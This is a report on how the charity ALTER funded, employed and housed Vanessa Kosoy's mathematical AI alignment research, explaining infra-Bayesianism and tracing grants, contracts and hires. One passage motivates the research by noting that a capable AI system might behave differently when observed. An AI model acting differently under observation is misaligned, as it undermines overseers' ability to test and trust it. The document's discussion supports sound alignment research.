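# How ALTER supported learning-theoretic AI alignment research, and what came of it

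## What ALTER is and what research it chose to support

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is a small charity in Israel that works on catastrophic and existential risks, which could kill a large part of humanity or all of it. From 2022 it raised money, hired mathematicians and offered a prize to support the learning-theoretic agenda, a line of research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. The agenda is the work of Vanessa Kosoy, a former software engineer who turned to alignment in about 2015. She wants a mathematical theory of learning agents that can be used to prove that an alignment method works under stated assumptions.

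David Manheim began setting up ALTER in 2021. In mid-2022, ALTER announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum. By then it had its first grants, an operations manager and registration as an *amutah*, an Israeli non-profit. It planned to build up academic and policy work in Israel on preventing catastrophes, and it began with a conference on AI safety at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. The AI Safety Israel Conference (2022) lists Manheim on its organising committee as ALTER's director, one of the few facts about the charity that has an outside source. Nearly everything else about its history comes from ALTER's half-yearly updates or from Kosoy, and warrants the same caution as any charity's newsletter.

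Kosoy's very abstract mathematical agenda was only one of ALTER's projects, and ALTER's director spent most of his time on other things. Manheim and a policy fellow attended the review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention to look for ways to bring Israel, which has not joined the treaty, closer to it. ALTER also studied how Israel might watch for new pathogens by metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample at once, and campaigned for iodine in table salt. In mid-2023 it estimated that iodine deficiency lowered the IQ of the median child born in Israel by 4 points. A bill reached the Knesset, Israel's parliament, in December 2024, and a year later ALTER (2025) reported that the Health Ministry had committed to a regulation, which was still under review in mid-2026. AI policy and technical standards had become the charity's main work by the end of 2024,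 and ALTER (2026) still called them its primary focus.

Kosoy also sat on ALTER's board, as one of eight directors at the end of 2023. Her profile page lists her as director of AI research at ALTER and research lead at CORAL, the research group that grew out of the charity's support. Such overlaps are common in small charities, but they mean ALTER's accounts of the agenda's progress are not independent. ALTER's updates also contain no real argument for choosing this agenda over its rivals. Proximity was probably part of the reason ALTER chose it. Kosoy already worked from Israel, according to a notice for a discussion evening, *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, and she helped correct ALTER's website before the launch.

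Kosoy advertised for a mathematician in April 2022 and announced the prize that September. ALTER hired Vadim Weinstein with money from the philanthropic fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and had to look for other funding when FTX collapsed later that year. In the second half of 2023, a separate project in the United States took over most of the hiring. It employed Gergely Szucs and then, as ALTER (2024) reported, Alex Appel. Kosoy joined ALTER's staff in 2024 on a contract from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In March and April 2025, ALTER ran an online course in mathematical alignment with the Monastic Academy, which the newsletter *EA Organization Updates* (2025) advertised at a refundable $200. By mid-2025 the team was a separate organisation (ALTER 2025), but a year later Kosoy's salary still came through ALTER.

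### Why one would want a theorem about an agent

Much of the evidence about whether an AI system is safe comes from watching how it behaves in tests, which only cover some situations. The worrying cases are those the tests miss, either because nobody thought to try them or because the system is capable enough to behave differently when observed. A theorem covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody has imagined.

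In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a proposal for a further hire, Kosoy says the theory could be used to analyse rigorously how an unaligned agent might do harm, and to prove that an alignment protocol works "under clear, well-defined assumptions". Given such a proof, people can debate whether its assumptions hold for a system and its surroundings, which is a narrower and often better question than whether the system seems trustworthy. But the assumptions may not hold in practice. A proof about agents with unlimited computing time, for example, need not apply to any machine that someone could build.

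In his introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Petillo argues that precision is useful even before anyone proves anything. People ask whether a machine has "goals" or "understanding", and without definitions their disagreements become "a clash of intuitions". Defining the terms makes it possible to find out that someone is wrong.

Kosoy builds on learning theory because an advanced AI would have to learn most of what it needs to know about the world and about what its users value. Learning theory studies mathematically how well a learner can do this. It starts from a *hypothesis class*, the set of possible descriptions of the world that the learner considers. For example, a learner might face a machine with two buttons, where each day exactly one button pays out 1 and the other pays nothing. It considers two hypotheses: either the left button pays out on 90% of days, independently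 from day to day, or the right button does. It starts by considering them equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The learner therefore presses whichever button has paid out more often so far, choosing left in a tie.

Someone who knew the right hypothesis from the start would earn 0.9 a day. The learner earns a little less, because it sometimes backs the wrong button early on. The shortfall is its *regret*. Over T days,

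regret = T × (best average daily reward for someone who knows the hypothesis) − (the learner's expected total reward).

In this game the regret is at most about 1.1, a little over one day's payout, however long the game lasts. This is better than the usual goal, which is regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the loss per day shrinks towards zero. When learning theorists say that an agent can learn a hypothesis class, they normally mean that it has this kind of guarantee.

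### Where the guarantee breaks

The bound of 1.1 depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the true world is exactly one of the learner's hypotheses. This assumption fails if the machine alternates between paying on right and paying on left, a very simple pattern that the learner's hypotheses don't include. On day one the learner has no evidence and presses left, but right pays. Right is now ahead, so the learner presses right on day two, but left pays. The count is level again, so it presses left on day three, and the cycle repeats. The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly but never earns anything, while someone who always pressed the same button would be paid on half the days.

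Adding alternation to the list lets the learner cope with that machine. But every deterministic learner has some sequence that defeats it every day by paying on the button it doesn't press. Computing that sequence takes about as much effort as running the learner. So if a learner considers only worlds that are easier to compute than itself, as a real machine more or less has to, a world only slightly harder to compute than those on its list can defeat it every day.

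An agent in the real world is in a much worse situation than one in the button game. The world is far bigger than anything the agent can hold in memory, and a complete description of it would have to include a complete description of the agent itself, so the agent can only have approximate hypotheses. When every hypothesis is false, Bayesian updating tends to settle on the one that best predicts the whole stream of observations. That hypothesis may predict many irrelevant details well but get the one detail that the reward depends on wrong.

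Other learners cause a sharper version of the difficulty, which game theorists call the *grain-of-truth problem*. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some positive probability to what the opponent really does. If two players each assume that the other reacts only to the last three moves, each has to keep track of the whole game so far to find out which of these three-move opponents it faces. Each player's behaviour therefore depends on more than three moves, so neither is in the other's hypothesis class. Letting each consider opponents with a memory of ten moves, or a thousand, takes more computation and gives the same result. Some special constructions avoid the problem, but learners that model each other do not generally fit inside each other's models. Kosoy's complaint is that this limits what classical learning theory can establish about situations with several agents,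 which include any in which an AI system deals with people.

### Infra-Bayesianism and a choice between two arms

Kosoy worked out an answer with Alex Appel, called infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, which gives a definite probability to everything that might happen. Infra-Bayesianism also allows a hypothesis to be a *credal set*, a convex set of distributions (any mixture of two members is also a member). A hypothesis can then specify the parts of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest open. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set, and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

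A choice between two arms of a gambling machine shows how an infra-Bayesian agent differs from a Bayesian one. Arm A pays 1 with a probability that the agent knows only to lie between 0.4 and 0.7. Arm B always pays 0.5. An infra-Bayesian agent that takes the whole interval as its credal set picks B, because A's expected value could be as low as 0.4. A Bayesian agent must first put probabilities on the interval. If it spreads them uniformly, A has an expected value of (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55, so it picks A.

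Neither agent made a mistake. The Bayesian's 0.55 comes from a uniform prior, which the problem did not supply. A second Bayesian who thinks the bottom of the interval is likelier, assigning probability 3/4 to 0.4 and 1/4 to 0.7, values A at 0.475 and picks B. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids choosing among priors, but if A's true probability is 0.7, it gives up an average of 0.2 per pull for a guarantee it didn't need. Someone with reason to think the high values are as likely as the low ones should take arm A, and would be right to consider the worst-case rule too cautious.

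The worst-case rule looks better when no reasonable prior captures the agent's ignorance. In the button game, suppose the agent's hypothesis is only that one button pays each day, with no probabilities for which. Always pressing the same button, left or right, could earn nothing. Tossing a fair coin earns 0.5 a day on average in every case, provided the machine's choice of button doesn't depend on the result of the toss, so the worst-case rule recommends the coin. The coin does as well against a machine designed to exploit the agent's habits as against the alternating machine. A Bayesian agent never has a strict reason to toss a coin, because under its own prior some definite choice is always at least as good.

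An agent that follows the worst-case rule can still learn. A single credal set represents uncertainty the agent does not expect to resolve, while a class of several credal sets lets it learn which set is right. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about arm A, that its payout probability varies from day to day between 0.4 and 0.7, or between 0.75 and 0.9. A long enough run of pulls will separate the two, because the average payout ends up below 0.7 or above 0.75. The agent then settles on B if the lower range is right and on A if the higher one is. Its regret is the gap between its reward and what someone who knew the right credal set could have guaranteed, which is 0.5 per pull under the lower range and 0.75 under the higher. Each experimental pull of A adds at most 0.1 to regret under the lower range, and each pull of B adds 0.25 under the higher.

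The theory still assumes realizability, but in a weaker form. The truth has to lie inside one of the credal sets, rather than be identical with a hypothesis. A learner much smaller than the world has some chance of meeting this condition, because it can describe part of the world correctly and leave the rest unspecified. The assumption can still fail. An agent that wrongly took 0.75 as the floor for arm A would choose A with confidence and might earn 0.3. Wider sets are more likely to contain the truth but give weaker guarantees, and the theory does not remove this trade-off.

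nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* defines the subject as reinforcement learning (learning from reward) in the non-realizable setting, and says the full theory uses *infradistributions*, a generalisation of credal sets. Kosoy and Appel hoped it would also have uses beyond learning. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism solves, completely formally, at least a very large class of the problems behind *updateless decision theory*, a proposal for how an agent should choose when, for instance, somebody has already predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. People had discussed the proposal for years without fully turning it into mathematics. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel (who writes as "Diffractor") also proposed, "more speculatively", applications to groups of agents and to agents that reason about themselves.

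### Traps and physicalism

The idea of a *trap* comes up throughout the agenda. A trap is a bad outcome from which a learner cannot recover by further trial and error. If one of two buttons permanently breaks the machine and the learner cannot know in advance which, no strategy has low regret in both possible cases. Learning theorists often get their guarantees by assuming that there are no traps. Kosoy lists navigating traps among the things her theory should explain, which seems right for a programme about catastrophes.

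In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, hypotheses describe the universe and the computations it runs, without giving the agent a privileged place, whereas standard theories of learning separate the agent from its environment. Kosoy bases a proposed alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, on the physicalist theory. The protocol is intended to let an AI reliably learn its user's values and act on them, and Kosoy (2023) calls it "hypothesized" in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

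### The agenda before 2022

Kosoy began this work without ALTER, and dates her first description of the agenda to 2018. When she appeared on Filan's podcast in March 2021, she was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that was then the best-known institution for mathematical work on alignment. She still held that position in April 2022, when Filan interviewed her again in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). She also had support from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. The agenda could not have relied on MIRI's backing alone for long, because by mid-2024 ALTER was describing the institute as shifting away from mathematical AI safety.

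Infra-Bayesianism began when Appel took an interest in some scattered posts of Kosoy's about incomplete models, which are descriptions of the world that leave part of it open. The two worked on the idea for five months before they published the introduction to their sequence of posts. The posts are difficult, and a note later added to the top of the introduction discourages people from reading the sequence because its notation is obsolete and it is "not optimized for pedagogy". Physicalism followed in November 2021, in a main post and two posts of proofs, which the hosting site estimates take 42, 21 and 25 minutes to read.

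By the spring of 2022 the agenda had its founding definitions, its first theorems and a theory of agents inside the physical world. Most of this work was on internet forums, in a form that few outsiders could follow. Kosoy and Appel had done most of the infra-Bayesian part. Kosoy thought many of the remaining problems were ready for other mathematicians to work on in parallel, so paying salaries was an obvious way for a sponsor to help.

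## Paying for the research and giving it a legal home

ALTER started on small grants. Longterm Wiki's grant database entry *Three months of setup costs for a new organization* records $5,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund to Manheim himself in October 2021. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, ALTER had received $400,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises a few large donors on grants, and over $150,000 from EA Funds, which includes the Infrastructure Fund. It had also received $320,000 from the FTX Future Fund, which paid for Weinstein's work with Kosoy.

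### What the FTX collapse did

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, a few months after ALTER's launch. ALTER stopped spending the grant and put the remainder in a separate account, partly in case it could be returned to the people FTX had defrauded. More urgently, ALTER's bank responded to the FTX grant by barring the charity from receiving money from international organisations, including grants unrelated to FTX. EA Israel, the country's effective altruism group, was a possible source of loans in the meantime. ALTER had expected its money to last until the end of 2024, but now expected it to last until the end of 2023, and only if the grants it was still waiting for arrived.

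ALTER (2023) described the banking trouble as largely over by the middle of that year, but a settlement with the FTX debtors (the bankrupt companies) took longer. ALTER reported in its end-of-2023 update that it had returned the unused money under the settlement. It did not have to return the roughly one third of the grant that it had spent or committed before the bankruptcy. The grant was $320,000, so ALTER returned about $213,000 and kept about $107,000. This was probably a good outcome for ALTER, since a small charity can return unspent money much more easily than it can repay money already spent on a salary.

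### A lottery winner and two overlapping grants

ALTER still needed money to pay a mathematician. In mid-2023 it had a promise of funding from the winner of a donor lottery, in which donors pool their contributions and one of them is drawn to decide where all the money goes. ALTER did not say how much the winner promised. A donor lottery is meant to give the winner enough money to justify spending weeks looking into an obscure option, which would not be worthwhile for someone giving a few hundred dollars. That suits an agenda as hard to assess as Kosoy's. With more money, ALTER hoped to hire several researchers and a research manager, and to run an internship programme or workshops on the agenda, though it called all of these plans very tentative.

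At the end of 2023, ALTER announced its next, larger award of $339,900 from SFF's grant round. Of this, $316,900 came from Lightspeed Grants, another funder in the round, and $23,000 came from SFF. Lightspeed's money was for learning theory only. SFF had meant its own allocation first for ALTER's general expenses and then for learning theory, but it counted the Lightspeed grant towards the total and added only the difference. As a result, about 93% of the award was for learning theory.

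ALTER said in mid-2024 that the combined grant had left its core work short of money for the year. By then, the learning-theoretic agenda was better funded than the charity itself.

### ARIA's money and its terms

In April 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious and speculative research, invited proposals for the theory behind its £59m Safeguarded AI programme. Under the programme's original plan, people, later with help from AI systems, would write a formal model of the part of the world in which an AI system would act, and a specification of what that system must avoid. The system would come with a proof, which a computer could check, that the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit. Because nobody can be sure which model is right, the call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), describes a class of probabilistic models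 and requires the limit to hold for all of them.

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000. A system passes if its probability of causing harm ranges from 2 to 8 in 10,000 across the class. It fails if even one model in the class gives a probability of 12 in 10,000, however unlikely that model seems. The call probably suited Kosoy better than most, because infra-Bayesianism applies the same kind of worst-case rule to its credal sets. The call also describes credal sets as an "elegant baseline" for combining probabilities with possibilities to which nobody has assigned any odds.

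However, ARIA did not want to fund her agenda unchanged. It wanted the theory projects to lead to a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that defined languages in which engineers could write models, specifications and proofs. It asked applicants to explain how their problem differed from the work they would have done without ARIA, and required them to set success criteria precise enough, at least in principle, for a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A team that found it had chosen the wrong problem could change course after talking to the programme's director.

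It is hard to tell how much these conditions changed Kosoy's research. ARIA had asked for models that people could build by combining smaller ones, and by mid-2025 she and Appel were working on *compositional* learning theory, which studies how a learner can exploit the world being made of parts. But Kosoy had written about compositional models in 2022, well before the call, so ARIA may just have paid her to pursue an interest she already had.

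ARIA offered up to £3.5m for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, which works out at an average of between about £220,000 and £350,000. The money was to run until September 2025. A smaller second phase, with an estimated budget of £1.9m, would last another year, and teams from the first phase had to apply for it alongside newcomers. Teams had to:

- report on progress and costs every quarter, and meet the other teams as often;
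- take part in a confidential survey twice a year, in which the teams rated one another's work and how well they collaborated;
- publish under open licences and promise not to use any patents aggressively;
- if they were outside the UK, show how the project would benefit the programme there.

These conditions are mild for a mathematician. An alignment researcher gives up almost nothing by publishing openly, and a survey of other specialists is a better check on abstract mathematics than most charitable funders can provide. But the survey results are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to judge the agenda.

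The page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists 22 theory projects, including "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", led by Kosoy at ALTER. It does not include the award amounts. If all 22 projects shared the £3.5m, they received about £160,000 each on average, but ARIA may have changed the budget and the awards were probably unequal. The page marks Kosoy's project as closed and most of the others as active, which suggests that hers ended with the first phase.

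ARIA has since moved the programme towards cybersecurity and appointed a new director. This is probably not why Kosoy's project ended, because ARIA announced at the time that the theory teams' contracts and funding would stay the same.

### Money until the end of 2027

In mid-2026, ALTER wrote that Kosoy and her team had funding until about the end of 2027, from "AISI / ARIA and Open Philanthropy". AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems and funds safety research for the government. ALTER does not explain "AISI / ARIA", but it most likely refers to the Alignment Project, a fund that AISI launched in July 2025 with ARIA among its backers. That would also explain how ARIA could still be providing money after marking the research project as closed on its own list.

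UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund drew more than 800 applications, of which AISI shortlisted 101. Staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before outside experts and a moderation board chose 60. The announcement describes three of the winners, and Kosoy's project is not among them. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m and totalled over £27m, an average of roughly £450,000. Recipients could also get computing credits and regular contact with an AISI researcher. That contact might be of considerable help to a team that works mainly with definitions and proofs, which has little use for computing credits.

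In a list of problems for researchers to solve, UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks for guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware. In particular, it calls for a language of hypotheses that favours simple ones and in which the best plan and the learner's regret can be computed in a manageable amount of time. It gives two of Kosoy's constructions, string machines and compositional polytope MDPs, as examples of what such a language might look like. This is better evidence of outside interest than anything in ALTER's updates, but it isn't an endorsement of the whole agenda.

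Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In its update, ALTER uses the old name for the funder of Kosoy's team and an abbreviation of the new name for the funder of a grant to ALTER itself, so the team's grant may be the older of the two. ALTER doesn't give the amount of either grant.

Kosoy wrote that CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the past year, which is the best figure for the cost of this work. She gave it in an unsuccessful request for money to hire a third researcher. The request is undated, but the team then consisted of Kosoy and Appel, so she probably wrote it after Szucs left in the first half of 2025. She listed ARIA, the donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and SFF as the sources of the money. MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund paid her directly, so neither ALTER's accounts nor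 CORAL's would show the full cost of the work.

It is unclear who will pay after 2027. AISI promised in its announcement that there would be another round of applications in the summer, but the fund's page now describes a similar programme as unlikely in 2026 and mentions other academic grants instead.

The table lists the main sums, including money for ALTER's other work, which explains some of what the charity did later. RAND is an American research institute that hired Manheim as a consultant through ALTER.

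| Date | Funder | Sum | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | $5,000 | Manheim | Three months of set-up costs |
| By July 2022 | SFF | $400,000 | ALTER | No breakdown |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $320,000 (ALTER later returned about two thirds) | ALTER | Weinstein's work, perhaps with other uses |
| 2023 | Donor lottery | No figure | Apparently the US project | A researcher for the agenda |
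| Late 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $316,900 | ALTER, with the option of passing some to the US project | Learning theory |
| Late 2023 | SFF | $23,000 | ALTER | General expenses, then learning theory |
| From 2024 | RAND | No figure | ALTER | Work on biological risks, including those from AI |
| From 2024 | ARIA | No figure (up to £3.5m for all theory projects) | Ashgro, with ALTER as subcontractor | "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" |
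| Mid-2025 | Open Philanthropy and two SFF grantors | No figure | ALTER | AI policy only |
| To about the end of 2027 | AISI / ARIA and Open Philanthropy | No figure | CORAL, with Kosoy's salary through ALTER | The agenda |
| To the end of 2028, tentatively | Coefficient Giving and SFF grantors | No figure | ALTER | The charity's base budget |

### Who employed the researchers

Kosoy's small group of mathematicians needed an organization to sign contracts and run payroll for it, and it went through several arrangements in four years.

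At first ALTER employed Weinstein itself, so nobody had to found a new organisation. But anything that affected ALTER could also affect the research agenda. When the bank stopped foreign transfers, it stopped them for the whole charity. A funder who cared only about learning theory had to send the money to an organisation that also campaigned about salt.

Ashgro was the fiscal sponsor of the US project that took over most of the hiring in 2023. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money, signs contracts and employs staff for a project with no legal status of its own. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* explains that projects use one because some funders give only to public charities registered in the US, and setting up such a charity is slow and expensive. ALTER wanted the project to pay for learning-theory research outside Israel, and apparently moved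 the lottery money there. It also considered asking for part of the Lightspeed grant to be sent to the project.

Ashgro, the sponsor, typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue for this, depending on factors such as the project's size and number of employees. If all of the $400,000 that Kosoy reports had passed through Ashgro, the fee would have been $20,000 to $40,000, but the real figure must be lower because some of the money went directly to her. That seems a reasonable price for employing mathematicians in another country, and it is much less than an administrator's salary.

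Ashgro also looks for projects that focus on AI safety and are funded mainly by donations or grants. A project devoted only to learning theory fit that description much better than ALTER as a whole would have, given ALTER's work on pathogens and iodine.

ALTER called the new project independent from the beginning, but it was independent mainly in law. ALTER also called it ALTER-US and a "sister-project". On a donation page from when it was named the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, Kosoy advises and manages the research while Manheim handles operations and management. The same two people were therefore in charge of the agenda at both ALTER and the new project. They didn't have to find and train a new manager, but the separation also gave the agenda no new oversight.

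The ARIA award made the structure more complicated. ARIA, a British agency, paid Ashgro, an American charity that held the contract. Ashgro subcontracted to ALTER, an Israeli charity, which employed Kosoy and charged for a small amount of Manheim's time. Kosoy led the research and managed the team in the US, whose members worked for Ashgro.

This arrangement let Kosoy have an ordinary job in Israel while Appel and Szucs kept theirs in the US, and ARIA had to deal with only one party. But it required an extra contract and added a second organisation with administrative costs to cover. It also made the record less clear. ARIA lists the project under ALTER's name and does not mention Ashgro, so anyone relying on ARIA's page would reasonably conclude that ALTER held the award.

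ALTER reported in mid-2025 that CORAL, by then a separate organisation, had new support of its own. CORAL's page on the same donation site, titled *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project*, still lists it as a fiscally sponsored project. CORAL therefore seems to have separated from ALTER without becoming a charity itself, relying on a sponsor for its legal status.

The separation let funders judge the agenda on its own and gave CORAL some protection if ALTER ran out of money. But it was incomplete, because in mid-2026 ALTER still helped with administration and paid the salary of Kosoy, CORAL's head. If ALTER had closed or its bank had frozen its account again, Kosoy would have had to find another employer.

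### Why a mixed charity was hard to fund

ALTER applied to SFF again in 2024. It received a small "speculation grant", which individual SFF grantors can make before the main decisions, but nothing in the main round. Applicants requested far more money than SFF had. According to ALTER, one grantor said that Israel was not a priority country, and another said that generalist organisations with several priorities were harder to evaluate.

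ALTER had a fair answer to the remark about Israel, since its policy work was almost entirely international and only its efforts to develop researchers were mainly local. A grantor who thought it worked on Israeli policy was mistaken, though the name ALTER Israel, which the charity used in its own updates, probably contributed to the mistake.

ALTER had less of an answer to the complaint about generalists, which it called unfortunate. To assess ALTER in 2024, a grantor would have needed a view on infra-Bayesianism, the Biological Weapons Convention, AI standards and the effect of iodine on children. Hardly anyone is competent in all of these, and a grantor with dozens of applications to read will reasonably prefer one they can understand. A funder can avoid the problem by paying for a single project, as Lightspeed did, but then nobody pays for the accounting and management that all the projects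 share. Splitting off the mathematicians was a sensible response, but it left ALTER without the project that had brought in its largest grant of 2023.

### Grants, contracts and the turn to AI policy

Contracts were another way around the difficulty. A grant usually restricts what the charity may spend it on. When ALTER sells its time under a contract, it can spend whatever it earns above its costs as it likes. This was part of the reason ALTER took on its contracts with RAND and for ARIA. For example, its campaign for iodised salt used an inexpensive lobbyist. Charitable grants generally could not pay for lobbying, but contract income could.

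ARIA expected to use its basic grant agreement for awards of this kind. The money may therefore have left ARIA as a grant but reached ALTER as a subcontractor's income, with fewer restrictions on any surplus. In mid-2025 ALTER counted the overhead and reimbursements from ARIA among its unrestricted funds, so funding for the mathematical agenda, which ALTER had at first raised money to support, was now helping in a small way to cover ALTER's own costs.

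Contract income had drawbacks. The client decides what the work is about and can stop funding it, and ALTER could not disclose the details of what it planned with RAND. At the end of 2024, contracts accounted for almost all of the income ALTER expected in 2025, and it did not know whether they would continue after October. It said it had very little money in reserve. By mid-2026 the RAND work had ended.

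In these years ALTER moved steadily towards AI policy. The war that began in October 2023 almost stopped its work on infectious disease, the weapons convention and salt, because the Israeli government had little attention for anything else. Work on international AI standards did not depend on Israeli ministries. In the first half of 2024, ALTER joined a consortium on AI safety run by the American standards institute, NIST. Manheim then helped draft the European Union's code of practice for AI models, arguing for external auditing, and became an author of an international standard on human oversight of AI systems.

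ALTER argues that this slow work is worthwhile because laws and courts often require organisations to follow accepted practice without defining it, and standards help to define it. The standard on oversight, for example, is meant to establish that putting a person nominally "in the loop" is not enough. It was close to publication in mid-2026, but following it will be voluntary.

Policy and standards were already ALTER's main work at the end of 2024, when it had just failed in SFF's main round. The grants from Open Philanthropy and two SFF grantors, which could pay only for AI policy, came the following year. The timing suggests that these grants did not start the change in ALTER's work, but they made it hard to reverse. A charity whose grants cover one activity will mostly do that activity, especially once the contracts that paid for everything else end.

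The policy work also appears to have been better for ALTER's finances. At the end of 2025, ALTER reported that it had enough money for its basic work through most of 2026. Six months later it had tentative funding until the end of 2028, though it was still finalising some of the grants.

It is unclear whether the policy work achieved more. In a mid-2026 update, ALTER wrote, as a recent example of its likely impact, that language models had put a 40% probability on its paper about AI audit boards having directly or indirectly informed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence, because a language model has no special access to what Hassabis read and ALTER does not say how it put the question. ALTER made no comparable claim in the update's two short paragraphs about Kosoy's team. One is about funding, and the other refers readers to CORAL for the research.

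## Hiring mathematicians for one agenda

Kosoy began the search for a mathematician on 19 April 2022 with an open call on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, and copied it to the Effective Altruism Forum. Kosoy offered between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, depending on the candidate's record, for remote work from almost anywhere. Applicants needed a record of proving original theorems.

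The researcher hired for the job could pick any of the open problems Kosoy had briefly described, or propose a new direction if Kosoy thought it important enough to the agenda's goals. Kosoy expected results "with minimal or no guidance". The researcher would write these up for academic venues or for places such as the Alignment Forum, and prepare technical talks. ALTER would rate the work by its estimated effect on the risk from AI rather than by the usual academic measures.

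These terms suited few people. Most people who can prove original theorems have spent years in universities, where a forum post on infra-Bayesianism does little for a career. Kosoy noted in the call that the article she linked to was out of date on the open problems, and the posts on infra-Bayesianism were very hard to read. An outsider would have had to work out much of the current state of the research alone, because Kosoy, who knew it best, planned to give little or no guidance.

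The call drew four comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, all from one exchange. A reader asked how much a candidate needed to know about alignment, and suggested advertising on mathjobs.org if the job was open to people with no previous interest in existential risk. Kosoy replied that knowing about alignment was useful but not strictly necessary. She planned to search more widely later, partly because she didn't understand the academic job market and didn't want to put a huge effort into studying it. But she said maybe she should do it if posting an advertisement was enough, and asked whether computer scientists had a similar site and whether an advertisement could leave out the location.

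The reader then suggested two job sites. The American Mathematical Society runs one, which mostly lists university jobs, and the other covers a wider range of employers and subjects. Both charged employers several hundred dollars to register, and the reader didn't know whether either accepted remote jobs. Kosoy thanked him and did not say whether she would use them.

The suggestion was good. A few hundred dollars is very little next to a salary of at least $60,000, and a mathematics site could have reached more suitable candidates. Kosoy required applicants to have proved original theorems and treated knowledge of alignment as optional, but she advertised to readers who probably knew about alignment and hadn't proved any.

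### The first hire

ALTER hired Vadim Weinstein sometime between the call and its end-of-2022 update, which it published late, in January 2023. FTX's philanthropic fund had given ALTER money specifically for this post, separately from its grant for the charity's operations (ALTER, 2022). In the January update, ALTER reported that Weinstein had been working with Kosoy and that it was "excited about potential progress". By then it was looking for another way to pay him.

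Less than five months later, in June 2023, ALTER wrote that its first hire for the agenda "was not as successful as hoped" and that it was recruiting a new researcher. ALTER deserves some credit for admitting the disappointment in a newsletter that its donors could read, but it did not explain what it had hoped for, what had gone wrong or when Weinstein had left.

In its updates, ALTER does not credit Weinstein with any paper or post on the agenda. He may be the Vadim Weinstein at the University of Oulu in Finland who published a paper on the theory of robotics with two co-authors in December 2022. The name and date fit, but the paper lists only European and Finnish funders, none of which connects him with ALTER.

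In *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle (2022) ask how little a robot can remember and still do its job. A complete history of the robot's actions and sensor readings grows at every step, so they look for summaries that the robot can update without going back to the full history. They call a summary *sufficient* if it always determines the next summary when combined with the next action and sensor reading. For example, a robot that only needs to know whether it has turned around an even or odd number of times can store a single bit and flip it at each turn. They show that the smallest systems for maintaining such summaries exist, up to reasonable assumptions about which systems count as equivalent, and that under some general conditions there is only one.

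If this is the same Weinstein, Kosoy might have chosen him because both were interested in what an agent with limited memory and computing power can do in a world much larger than itself. But the paper builds on its authors' earlier work on robots, not on Kosoy's agenda. That would suggest ALTER hired a capable mathematician with his own established line of research, which is roughly what the call had asked for.

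### What ALTER planned to do differently

Along with its verdict, ALTER announced that Kosoy would give future researchers more interaction and guidance, and that it would hire people only once it understood their concrete plans for working on the agenda. Both changes reversed terms of the 2022 call, under which the researcher would get little guidance and could choose a problem after starting. ALTER apparently concluded that it had left Weinstein too much on his own.

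That may be right, but FTX's collapse is at least as good an explanation. ALTER lost the use of the grant in November 2022, seven months after the call, so Weinstein probably had only a few months of secure funding and good reason to look for other work. That is also little time to learn a difficult new theory and prove something in it. Kosoy and Appel themselves had worked on the theory for five months before they published their introduction to it, so even a well-supervised newcomer might have had nothing to publish when the money stopped.

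ALTER did not mention FTX in its comments on the hire, although it listed the resulting banking trouble as a separate problem in the same update. The first hire is poor evidence that the original terms were at fault, but the two changes were still sensible because they required little and would have helped a newcomer anyway.

### Two people who knew the agenda

The project in the United States hired Gergely Szucs in the second half of 2023. At the end of that year, ALTER reported that he was completing work on infra-Bayesian physicalism. He therefore probably already knew the agenda when he started, or learned it very quickly. He tentatively planned to work next on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents that learn from reward. ALTER thought this might involve decision-estimation coefficients, which measure how hard it is for a learner to earn reward and gather information at the same time.

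Szucs's main public output was a post that used physicalism to interpret quantum physics. Manheim mentioned it in a half-yearly update in May 2024, where he also wrote that the American work had "promising directions but no additional concrete outputs" (Davidmanheim, 2024, *ALTER Israel*). The two remarks are consistent only if a forum post does not count as a concrete output. That is a stricter standard than Kosoy set in the 2022 call, which explicitly allowed researchers to publish on the Alignment Forum.

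According to Kosoy's *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment researchers* (2025), Szucs also co-organised a series of lectures and homework discussions for people who wanted to work on the agenda. Kosoy posted the recordings in October 2025. Szucs had left by then, after one to two years in the job. ALTER wrote in mid-2025 that he had decided to leave "to pursue interests unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment".

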